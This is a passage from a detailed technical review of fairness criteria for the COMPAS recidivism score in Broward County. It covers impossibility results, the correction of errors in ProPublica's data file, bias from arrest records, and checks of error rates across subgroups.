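Yes-or-no flags leave more room to nearly satisfy the criteria together. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners usually accept small differences, and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false positive rates may be satisfactory in some settings. They allowed a margin for each rate and looked for combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's equation. Even when base rates differed moderately, they found many possible models whose false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values were nearly equal across groups. Experiments on five real datasets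 supported this. Such models were often easier to find when the decision-maker could select only a few people.

Broward's base rates allow such a combination. If white defendants' ratings stayed the same and a different rule for Black defendants had a PPV of 64% and a false negative rate of 52.5%, its false positive rate would be 28.3% by Chouldechova's equation. All three figures are within five percentage points of those for white defendants. The rule would flag 38% of Black defendants, compared with 59% under COMPAS, and would miss many more recidivists. That exact equality is impossible is therefore a weak argument against reducing the 21-point gap in false positive rates, although reducing it has drawbacks, which are discussed under altered predictors.

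### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when a calibrated score can also equalise a single error rate across groups. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they measured the false positive rate as the average score of non-recidivists and the false negative rate as 1 minus the average score of recidivists.

The method of Pleiss and colleagues makes predictions worse for the group with the smaller error. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because people picked at random recidivate at the base rate on average. Both of the group's errors rise as the method replaces more scores, and the designer stops when the chosen error matches the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative has lower error, provided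 that nobody can improve the predictions for the group with the larger error. They also proved that equalising a different error measure as well is impossible without perfect prediction.

They were uneasy about their solution because it achieves equality by harming one group without helping the other, and it discards information about randomly chosen people. When they applied it to income predictions for men and women, equalising false negatives widened the gap in false positives.

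When Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise false positives on COMPAS predictions, the method failed altogether. The two-level score described earlier shows why. If the method withheld every white defendant's score, they would all receive the white base rate of 0.39, which is still below the average of 0.48 for Black non-recidivists. The same problem occurs in reverse for false negatives. Withholding every Black defendant's score would reduce the average for Black recidivists from 0.55 to 0.51, still above the average of 0.45 for white recidivists. They concluded that the useful remedy would be better prediction for Black defendants, through more data or more informative traits.

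Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found another way to combine the criteria, requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no flag produced by a single cut-off. The theorem does not rule this out because the average scores of recidivists and non-recidivists can still differ between groups. The approach works if the data are informative enough to produce a flag with equal error rates and if, in each group, the recidivism rate is at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among everyone else.

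Suppose, as in the case with a PPV of 70%, that a rule achieved the white error rates in both groups. Flagged defendants could receive scores of 0.70 if Black and 0.59 if white, and unflagged defendants could receive 0.40 if Black and 0.29 if white. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.54 separates flagged from unflagged defendants in both groups. Reich and Vijaykumar used that cut-off on the Broward scores and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the new scores calibrated. Their method changes some scores at random. It also leaves the flag with different predictive values in the two groups, so it cannot satisfy both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's.

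### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, asked how much a predictor must violate the criteria when it cannot satisfy them all. Their equation applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

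Miscalibration is the difference in recidivism rates between groups at the same score, added up over all scores. Imbalance is the difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome, added up over both outcomes. Both sums give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 for recidivism and 0 otherwise. The last term is one group's share of the recidivists minus its share of the non-recidivists.

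Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". It is zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, which implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. A more accurate score has a smaller budget.

They also give a version for yes-or-no flags, which can be applied to ProPublica's counts. Black defendants make up 66.3% of the recidivists and 54.7% of the non-recidivists, a difference of 0.116. Treated as a score, the flag is 0.62 for everyone flagged and 0.32 for everyone else, with a mean squared error of 0.226. The budget is the difference multiplied by the mean squared error, or 0.0263. Differences in predictive values account for 0.0116 of it, and differences in error rates for 0.0147.

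By this measure, the flag violates the two standards more equally than the public dispute suggests. Most of the miscalibration comes from the Low band, where part of the difference between the groups exists only because the band covers several scores. If COMPAS had produced white defendants' error rates in both groups, the budget would have been almost the same, at 0.0264, and would have consisted entirely of differences in predictive values.

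Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on the Broward data by training four kinds of model to predict recidivism, rather than using Northpointe's own scores. They left race out of the inputs and added the other inputs a few at a time. Total unfairness closely followed the equation and fell as the models became more accurate, but its division between miscalibration and imbalance shifted. They then tried standard methods for making predictions fairer. Those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they often increased the total by making the predictions less accurate. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model for imbalance among recidivists only, the imbalance among non-recidivists reversed direction.

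The total unfairness "budget" can be small even when individual violations are large, because unfairness against one group at some scores can cancel unfairness against the other group elsewhere. The weights come from the algebra and do not reflect how much each violation harms anyone. More accuracy reduces the total, but a particular gap may still grow. The equation takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes measured on a scale, Elzayn and Goldin constructed an imperfect predictor that satisfies both calibration and balance even though the groups have different average outcomes.

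### What the proofs leave open

None of the proofs establishes which criterion is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She does show how a gap in error rates can lead to unequal penalties. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant a harsher penalty. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, the gap in Broward County would result in Black non-recidivists spending an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white non-recidivists. Her calculation does not apply where a high score leads to help instead of punishment.

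Some disparity in error rates was inevitable as long as predictive values stayed about equal, but the size and form of the disparity ProPublica found were not. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, Broward's base rates would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The recorded ratio was 1.91. In another case in the table above, predictive values and false positive rates are both equal, and the flag misses 68% of Black recidivists and 48% of white recidivists. That pattern favours Black defendants, and it is as consistent with the equation as the one ProPublica found.

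Meeting all the criteria would not prove that a score was fair either. Smola and Smola showed that, for any finite list of statistical comparisons, two groups can pass every one and still differ in a way the list does not cover. The practical importance of this is less clear, because in their test on the COMPAS data, the two most informative comparisons left a difference between Black and white defendants too small to measure.

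The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given. Errors in the arrest records or differences in policing could change Broward's base rates. Chouldechova's equation would also hold for corrected counts, so it cannot be used to check whether the recorded ones are correct.

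## Faults in the data file and in arrest as an outcome

For three years, almost everyone in the dispute worked from a data file with about a thousand too many recidivists. Northpointe's statisticians and Flores and colleagues both reanalysed ProPublica's data without noticing the error. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of the agency, found it by plotting the dates of COMPAS screenings. He described it in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*.

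### The 998 extra recidivists

ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. The two-year file should have excluded these people, but ProPublica kept anyone who had either two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. It therefore kept a person scored in September 2014 and arrested again in March 2015, but dropped anyone scored that month who had no new arrest.

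This rule let in 998 recidivists from after the cut-off date, on top of the 2,253 who belonged in the file. Removing the 998 cuts the file from 7,214 people to 6,216 and the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein ran a survival analysis, which can use incomplete follow-up, on a fuller set of 10,331 people and estimated a two-year rate of 34%.

His appendix gives the counts by race, from which the rates below follow:

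| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, did not recidivate | 990 | 990 | 1,139 | 1,139 |
| Medium or High, did not recidivate | 805 | 805 | 349 | 349 |
| Low, recidivated | 532 | 375 | 461 | 314 |
| Medium or High, recidivated | 1,369 | 969 | 505 | 330 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
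| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it is a share of non-recidivists and the correction removes only recidivists. The false negative rate hardly changed, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra recidivists and 63% of the others. The positive predictive value had to fall, because the correction removes 623 correct flags and no wrong ones. ProPublica said COMPAS was right 61% of the time, but the corrected figure is 52%.

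ProPublica's main finding therefore holds after its error is corrected, but Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker. The gap in predictive values between Black and white defendants grows from 3.8 points to 6.0, about 2.7 times the standard error. It grows because the faulty rule had inflated the number of white recidivists by 50% and the number of Black recidivists by 41%.

The correction also changes what a Medium rating means. In the published file, recidivists start to outnumber non-recidivists at a score just above 5. In the corrected file, that happens at almost 7, so most people who scored 5 or 6 had no new arrest within two years.

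Barenstein found smaller faults too. ProPublica dropped the last 756 people in its numbering for no apparent reason, and it calculated ages as of April 2016, which makes people scored in early 2013 about three years too old. One of its files on violent recidivism, with 4,743 people, leaves out anyone whose only new offence was non-violent, though they should be counted as not having reoffended violently. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, takes its 17.3% rate of violent recidivism from that file. The rate in ProPublica's larger sample was 11%.

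### People in custody and other gaps in the record

Reprocessing can correct a faulty cut-off date, but not the problems that Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) described in *It's COMPASlicated*. The group, which includes specialists in criminal justice as well as computer scientists, advises against using data files like the COMPAS one as general tests of fairness methods.

Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. ProPublica tried to deal with this by subtracting time in custody and dropping non-recidivists who had spent less than two years free. Barenstein estimates that this rule removed about one in ten of the non-recidivists scored before mid-January 2014, and nearly three in ten of those scored just before the April cut-off. A person whom police rearrested after a month stayed in the file however long the next jail term was, so long custody removed only non-recidivists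 from the error table.

The effect on the false positive rate is unknown, because it depends on how the missing people would have behaved. If they mostly had high scores, their absence narrows the range of scores in the file, which can make a tool look less accurate than it is. Statistical adjustment usually assumes that people with the same recorded traits are comparable whether or not a judge released them. But judges see things the records omit, such as details of the case or courtroom signs of a defendant's ties to the community.

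The follow-up period is also too long for evaluating pretrial decisions. An arrest after a defendant's case closes is no longer a pretrial failure and would call for a new assessment, but ProPublica's file still includes it as an outcome for the old score.

Race is also recorded with errors. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people designated Black. The Broward file also treats Hispanic as a race, whereas official American statistics usually treat it as an ethnicity. Such errors would affect who is counted as white more than who is counted as Black.

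Criminal history is used to predict reoffending, but it also depends on policing. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar and former public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man was "really bad news". Officials also decide which charges to book, whether to count convictions for conduct that is now legal, and how far back to look. Bao and colleagues add that assessors may bring racial assumptions to questions such as whether there is much crime in a defendant's neighbourhood. This concern applies more to the full questionnaire than to the recidivism score, because the company does not list that question among the score's inputs.

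Finally, the scores in the file do not determine what courts decide, because judges can ignore them and each jurisdiction chooses what a given score should lead to. Bao and colleagues cite research in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Equalising error rates in the data would not show how many people of each race a court would then detain.

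### Equal offending, unequal arrest

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom commit a new offence within two years. Police arrest 80% of the offenders in A, 60% of those in B, and nobody who is innocent. A score flags 350 of the 500 offenders and 150 of the 500 others in each group. Measured against actual offending, its false positive rate is 30% and its positive predictive value is 70% in both groups.

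An analyst who has only arrest records will calculate different rates, because offenders who escape arrest count as non-recidivists. In A, 100 offenders escape arrest, and the score had flagged 70 of them. The recorded false positive rate is therefore (150 + 70) / 600, or 36.7%, and the recorded predictive value is 280 / 500, or 56%. In B, 200 offenders escape arrest, and the score had flagged 140 of them. The recorded false positive rate is (150 + 140) / 700, or 41.4%, and the recorded predictive value is 210 / 500, or 42%.

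The score looks better on both measures in the group that police arrest more. If Broward police had simply been more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones after the scoring, the recorded gap in false positive rates would have been smaller than the true gap.

But unequal arrest also affects what goes into the score. If police arrested fewer of B's offenders in the past as well, B's members have shorter records and lower scores. Suppose the tool therefore flags only 250 of B's offenders and 70 of its other members:

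| | False positive rate, actual | Recorded | False negative rate, actual | Recorded | Predictive value, actual | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 36.7% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 56% |
| B, same flags as A | 30% | 41.4% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| B, lower scores | 14% | 24.3% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 46.9% |

The recorded figures for A and for the lower-scoring version of B look much like the corrected Broward figures for Black and white defendants, even though the two invented groups offend equally. The records also reverse the predictive values, so a flag appears more reliable in A when it is actually more reliable in B. Arrest records can neither confirm nor rule out that something like this happened in Broward.

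*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives a more extreme case, with ten yes-or-no risk factors and a 3% rate of violence in both groups. Heavier policing of one group has left its non-violent members with more of the risk factors. A flag is right more than 50% of the time in the less policed group and 11% in the other.

### How much error would overturn the findings

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how many "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being arrested, would be needed to change the conclusions about COMPAS. To simplify the algebra, they treated the records for Black defendants as correct and assumed that a share α of all white defendants were hidden recidivists. In effect, α measures how much more offending goes undetected among white defendants than among Black defendants.

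At α = 0.12, Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file reoffend at the same rate. The gap in error rates still cannot close, although many readers of the impossibility proofs would expect it to. About 295 white defendants recorded as non-recidivists now count as recidivists. Even if COMPAS had flagged none of them, the white false positive rate would be 29% (349 of about 1,193), still far below the 45% for Black defendants. If COMPAS had flagged them as often as it flagged the recorded white recidivists, the white rate would drop to 16%, and the predictive value would be 77% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

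Fogliato and colleagues also proved that counting hidden white recidivists, those who reoffended but were not arrested again, cannot shrink both error gaps. With ProPublica's figures, the gap in false positive rates shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than about 23% of these hidden recidivists, while the gap in false negative rates shrinks only if it flagged more than about 52%.

The finding that a score means the same for both groups is much more fragile. A chi-squared test of the ten deciles shows no significant racial difference in ProPublica's file (p = 0.49). Adding 20 hidden white recidivists, all with a score of 8, is enough to make the difference significant. When Fogliato and colleagues capped the hidden share at about a tenth of the recidivists at any score, they needed 30 hidden recidivists, spread over scores 6 to 8. In a regression test like the one Flores and colleagues used,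 calibration might fail at α = 0.04 and would fail at α = 0.07, or about 170 people, however the hidden recidivists were distributed.

The figures of 20 and 30 assume the most damaging pattern of errors possible, and nobody knows whether the real errors follow it. The same method can also show that a tool that looks biased may not be. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a score that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of white recidivists had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. In that case, an agency that adjusted the score using arrest data might have introduced a bias.

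### Who gets arrested for violent crimes

The crime determines which group's offending the records understate. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Researchers have often treated arrests for violence as more reliable, because police have less discretion over them.

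Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. Overall, police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

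| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These figures contradict the claim that police arrest Black offenders more readily for every kind of crime. Much of the difference in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was much lower for Black offenders.

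Lower arrest rates may have causes other than lenient treatment. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with a history of over-policing may be less willing to help investigators. After adjusting for the circumstances of the crime, they found small differences by race for assault and a larger one for robbery. The direction and size of the differences varied with the victim's race and the type of police agency, so they warn against treating any single number as the effect of race.

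These results may not apply to Broward. Florida is not one of the 16 states. The data cover only crimes known to police, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white. The rates are also per incident, whereas recidivism studies record whether a person was arrested at least once. Someone who commits three assaults, each with an independent 43% chance of arrest, has an 81% chance of at least one arrest. At 57% per assault, the chance is 92%, so the gap between the groups is smaller for repeat offenders.

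If Broward resembled those states, arrests would understate violent offending by Black defendants more than by white defendants. For general recidivism, which in ProPublica's data includes drug offences and driving with an expired licence, the bias could run the other way. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence. They are right to distinguish the two, but the Broward file contains no measure of reoffence, so their claim about reoffence rests on evidence about policing from elsewhere, which is mixed.

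### Still a benchmark in 2026

The file is still a standard test for fairness methods. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of the field, counts 30 uses of it, behind only a census file on income (48) and a German file on credit (37). *FairRF* (2026) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) both use it to compare ways of reducing bias, and *tensorFM* (2026) uses it as an ordinary test of prediction.

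Not all recent papers apply Barenstein's correction. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) uses all 7,214 people. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses ProPublica's regression sample of 6,172, in which 45.5% are recidivists. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) includes COMPAS among datasets that "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". However, *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) avoids the faulty selection by studying time to rearrest in the full cohort of around 10,000 people.

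The error does not affect comparisons of false positive rates for COMPAS itself, but a model trained on the published file learns a recidivism rate about nine percentage points too high, so its probabilities and predictive values will be wrong too. Even on the corrected file, a good result shows only that a method met some criterion on arrest records from one county, perhaps with less loss of accuracy than a rival method. That is weak evidence that the method would treat defendants more fairly, and it is no evidence of who actually reoffends.

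Researchers have practical reasons to keep using the file. According to Bao and colleagues, reviewers expect familiar benchmarks, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, while getting access to other criminal justice data can take months. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges their objections but reports COMPAS results as a technical comparison with earlier work. Bao and colleagues would prefer well-designed simulations. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) instead offers FairGround, a documented collection of 44 datasets, though nearly 60% of them come from the United States. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still uses COMPAS for one of its eight evaluations, although it loads three of the eight through FairGround.

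## Errors by sex, age, ethnicity and combinations of these

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about Black and white defendants, but the Broward file also records sex, age and four other ethnic labels (Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other). Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a given score means much the same for Black and white defendants, but this is not true for men and women.

### Women and men

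Larson and colleagues estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk recidivated within two years, compared with 61.2% of men rated high risk. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which can include people with incomplete follow-up, so the 998 extra recidivists in the two-year file should not affect these figures. Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, found that women were less likely than men to be rearrested at every level of predicted risk. A judge who interprets a score the same way for both sexes will therefore overestimate women's risk relative to men's.

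If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of recidivism, COMPAS was right more often about women than about men at low scores and less often at high scores, according to *Beyond Incompatibility*. Between scores of 4 and 7, accuracy hardly exceeded 60% for any group. This is to be expected if the score is calibrated, because about half the people with middling scores should then recidivate.

Women also received higher scores than men with similar records. In ProPublica's regression, women were 19.4% more likely than men to be rated above Low. Like the 45% figure for race, this applies only to the model's baseline profile, for which the chance was 21% for a woman and 18% for a man. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) used a different model, which included age, race, prior offences and juvenile record. It estimated that women's average decile score would have fallen from 4.05 to 3.60 had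 they been men, and that men's would have risen from 4.50 to 5.04 had they been women.

Northpointe's separate norm groups for men and women may be one reason women received higher ratings than similar men. If Broward ranked women against other women, and women's raw scores tend to be lower, a woman would get a higher decile than a man with the same raw score. But both models leave out drug problems, education and work, so differences in those inputs could also explain the result. On the violence scale, however, women had about half the odds of a higher rating that similar men had.

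Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it. Research Outreach reports that in Hamilton's study of 6,172 Broward arrestees, sex predicted reoffending better than other variables commonly found in risk tools. A tool that ignores sex therefore discards useful information, and much of the resulting harm falls on women.

### Age

Age had the largest effect on the score in ProPublica's regressions. The published coefficients give these chances of a rating above Low for a white man charged with a felony who had no prior offences and did not recidivate within two years:

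| Age | General recidivism score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 45% | 71% |
| 25 to 45 | 18% | 10% |
| Over 45 | 5% | 2% |

Since none of these men recidivated, every such rating is a false positive. The gap between the youngest and the oldest is much wider than the racial gap in the same model, where a Black man aged 25 to 45 had a 26% chance of a higher general score. (Larson and colleagues describe young defendants as "6.4 times more likely" to get a higher violence score. The coefficients make their chance about 7.4 times as high.)

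Younger people are rearrested more often, so false positive rates would differ by age even if each score corresponded to the same likelihood of rearrest at every age. The regression can't show whether the scores are consistent across ages in this way.

### Hispanic defendants

Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* compares Hispanic defendants with all other defendants in ProPublica's samples of 6,172 people for general recidivism and 4,020 for violent recidivism. Hispanic defendants had lower average scores, and their recidivism rates were 20% lower overall and 41% lower for violence. The scores also separated recidivists from non-recidivists less well among Hispanic defendants.

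| | Hispanic | Non-Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism rate in the High band | 57% | 75% |
| Violent recidivism rate in the Medium band of the violence score | 8% | 27% |
| Share of recidivists rated High | 14% | about 31% |
| Difference in average decile between recidivists and non-recidivists | about 1 | at least 2 |

Among Hispanic defendants, the general recidivism rate was only slightly higher in the High band than in the Medium band, and the difference was not significant. Their violent recidivism rate was lower in the Medium band than in the Low band.

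Hamilton ran the same slope-and-intercept test that Flores and colleagues had used for race. For general recidivism, the slopes differed (p = 0.015), so a given rise in score predicted a smaller rise in recidivism for Hispanic defendants. For violence, the intercepts differed (p = 0.04), so the score overpredicted their rate of violent arrest. Neither result would be significant at the 0.1% level that Flores and colleagues recommended for samples of this size.

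Some of these findings are based on small numbers of people. The larger sample includes at most 551 Hispanic defendants, the number left after subtracting the Black, white and "Other" defendants. Hamilton's percentages imply that only about 50 of them were in the High band, so the figure of 57% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The gap between 57% and 75% is larger than that, which suggests a real difference. The results for violent recidivism are less certain. Hamilton reports that the violent recidivism rate among Hispanic defendants was zero at scores of 7 and 10, but the sample can't contain more than about 65 Hispanic violent recidivists across all ten scores, so a zero at one score may be based on only a handful of people.

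COMPAS has a lower predictive value, Northpointe's measure, for Hispanic defendants, but it does slightly better for them on ProPublica's headline measure, the share of non-recidivists wrongly flagged. Hamilton therefore goes too far in concluding that one need not choose between the two measures because COMPAS does worse for Hispanic defendants on both. Hamilton takes ProPublica's measure to be the share of recidivists correctly flagged. At the stricter threshold, COMPAS misses 86% of Hispanic recidivists, which is poor prediction but doesn't harm the people missed.

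Other evidence suggests that COMPAS scores Hispanic defendants leniently on average. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* puts their average decile at 3.32 and estimates that it would have been 3.77 had they been white. Hamilton thinks cultural differences probably explain the weaker prediction, but the Broward data contain no measure of culture.

### Gaps hidden by combining traits

Checking each trait separately can miss large gaps between combinations of traits. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that flags all Black men and all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equal in size, the rule flags half of Black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, even when it is unintentional.

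A milder version might look like this, for 400 people who do not recidivate:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 flagged | 10 of 100 flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White | 10 of 100 flagged | 50 of 100 flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Both races | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Audits by race and by sex each find equal false positive rates of 30%, but Black men and white women are flagged five times as often as Black women and white men.

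Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, found a related problem in the Broward data. They trained a model to give white and non-white defendants similar average predictions, a criterion known as demographic parity. Gaps in predictions remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups combined as "non-white". The result shows that reducing the gap between two broad groups can leave other gaps in place, but it doesn't directly measure error rates.

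No imperfect predictor can have equal error rates across every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could always define a subgroup afterwards as the people whom the predictor got wrong. They therefore check only subgroups defined by fairly simple rules about recorded traits, such as "Black women under 25". Even then, the number of combinations grows very fast as traits are added. They prove that searching a rich family of subgroups for the worst gap is as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best-fitting rule in noisy data. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often do well enough in practice.

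### Small cells and false alarms

Sample size limits comparisons of error rates across these combinations more than computing does. Two sexes, three age bands and six ethnic groups make 36 cells. ProPublica's regression sample has 3,363 non-recidivists, or about 93 per cell on average, but most are Black or white men, so many of the other cells contain far fewer people.

Suppose a cell has 50 non-recidivists and the score flags 15 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. The 95% margin of error is

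1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.127

or about 13 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, a range wide enough to hide a gap as large as the one ProPublica reported between Black and white defendants. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

A second problem is that testing many cells can produce false alarms. If all 36 cells have the same true rate and an analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, 1.8 cells on average will look significantly different by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. With 50 people per cell and a true rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would typically be about 44%.

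The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each cell then needs a p-value below 0.0014, so the error rate in a cell of 50 people would have to differ from 30% by about 21 percentage points. The test will usually miss real gaps smaller than that.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, rather than the chance of having any. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/36, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The analyst then flags every cell up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the four smallest p-values were 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest were above their limits, this procedure would flag three cells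 and Bonferroni would flag one.

### Correcting predictions subgroup by subgroup

An agency that finds poor predictions for a subgroup can also try to correct them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard called multicalibration for a chosen list of subgroups, which may overlap but must each be reasonably large. The average prediction must be within a tolerance α of the actual rate at each level of predicted probability within each subgroup.

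To see how the method works, take 100 people with a prediction of 0.60, of whom 60 recidivate. The prediction is right for the 100 as a whole. But 20 of them are women, and only 9 of the women recidivate, a rate of 45%. With a tolerance of five points, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Search the list for a subgroup and prediction level where the average prediction is off by more than five points. Here it is women at 0.60, who are off by 15 points.
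2. Move the predictions for those people by the size of the error, so the women's predictions become 0.45.
3. Search again. The 80 men recidivate at a rate of 64%, which is within the tolerance. But the women now share a level with everyone else at 0.45, so that level needs a new check, as do overlapping subgroups such as people under 25.
4. Stop when no subgroup on the list is off by more than the tolerance at any level.

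The process eventually ends, even though correcting one subgroup can worsen the average error in another, because every correction reduces the overall mean squared error. If a set of people has an average error of δ, shifting all their predictions by δ lowers the mean squared error within that set by δ². For the 20 women, it falls by 0.15², from 0.27 to 0.2475.

If each correction covers at least 2% of the population and fixes an error of at least five percentage points, it lowers the population's mean squared error by at least 0.02 × 0.05², or 0.00005. A predictor that gives everyone the base rate starts with a mean squared error of at most 0.25, and the error can't go below zero, so the method must stop within 5,000 corrections.

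The same argument explains why multicalibration costs no accuracy, at least when accuracy means squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that their method can start from any existing predictor and end with one that is at least as accurate. The data requirements are more demanding. In their first, unrefined bound, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. Adding subgroups is cheap, and shrinking them is expensive. Repeated searches of the same data can also pick up chance patterns, and the method needs extra safeguards against this. (Later methods make similar corrections as cases arrive.)

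Multicalibration extends Northpointe's standard of fairness to more groups, so it still conflicts with ProPublica's. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare this to rain forecasts. If the chance of rain is accurately forecast as 80% in one city and 20% in another, dry days in the first city will still have had the higher forecast. In Broward, multicalibration would lower the predictions for high-scoring women but leave Black and white defendants with unequal false positive rates. It would also require the program to take account of sex, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed in 2016.

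### Automated searches of the Broward data

Two recent methods for finding badly served subgroups have been tried on COMPAS. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, looked for subgroups in which a score of 5 or more had an unusual predictive value. Their test gives each case a weight and changes the weights as little as possible until the gap disappears. The more the weights have to change, the stronger the evidence that the gap is real. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a tolerance of one percentage point.

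They flagged three subgroups:

- Black men under 25, whose predictive value was higher than that of white defendants
- women under 25, whose predictive value was below the overall average
- white defendants over 45, whose predictive value was also below average

A higher rating was thus more often right for young Black men and more often wrong for young women. The result for women fits the other evidence on sex. Tang and colleagues also found that the predictive value was below the white benchmark for Black women and above it for Black men. The small overall difference between Black and white defendants therefore hides two gaps in opposite directions, much as in the gerrymandering example.

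The abstract names white women as a subgroup with an unusually low "positive prediction rate", which would be the share of people flagged. The analysis, however, measures predictive value and singles out women under 25 and white defendants over 45.

The findings are also less certain than the method suggests. Tang and colleagues put the difference in predictive value between Black and white defendants at 1.8 to 5.8 points, with 95% confidence. One gets that interval by counting sampling error only for the 2,174 flagged Black defendants and treating the white figure as exactly known. Allowing for sampling error in both groups widens it to roughly 0 to 7.7 points. The same problem would affect the comparison for young Black men. Their proof that the procedure controls false alarms assumes that subgroups do not overlap, but their subgroups do. They also used ProPublica's two-year file, whose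 extra recidivists inflate predictive values.

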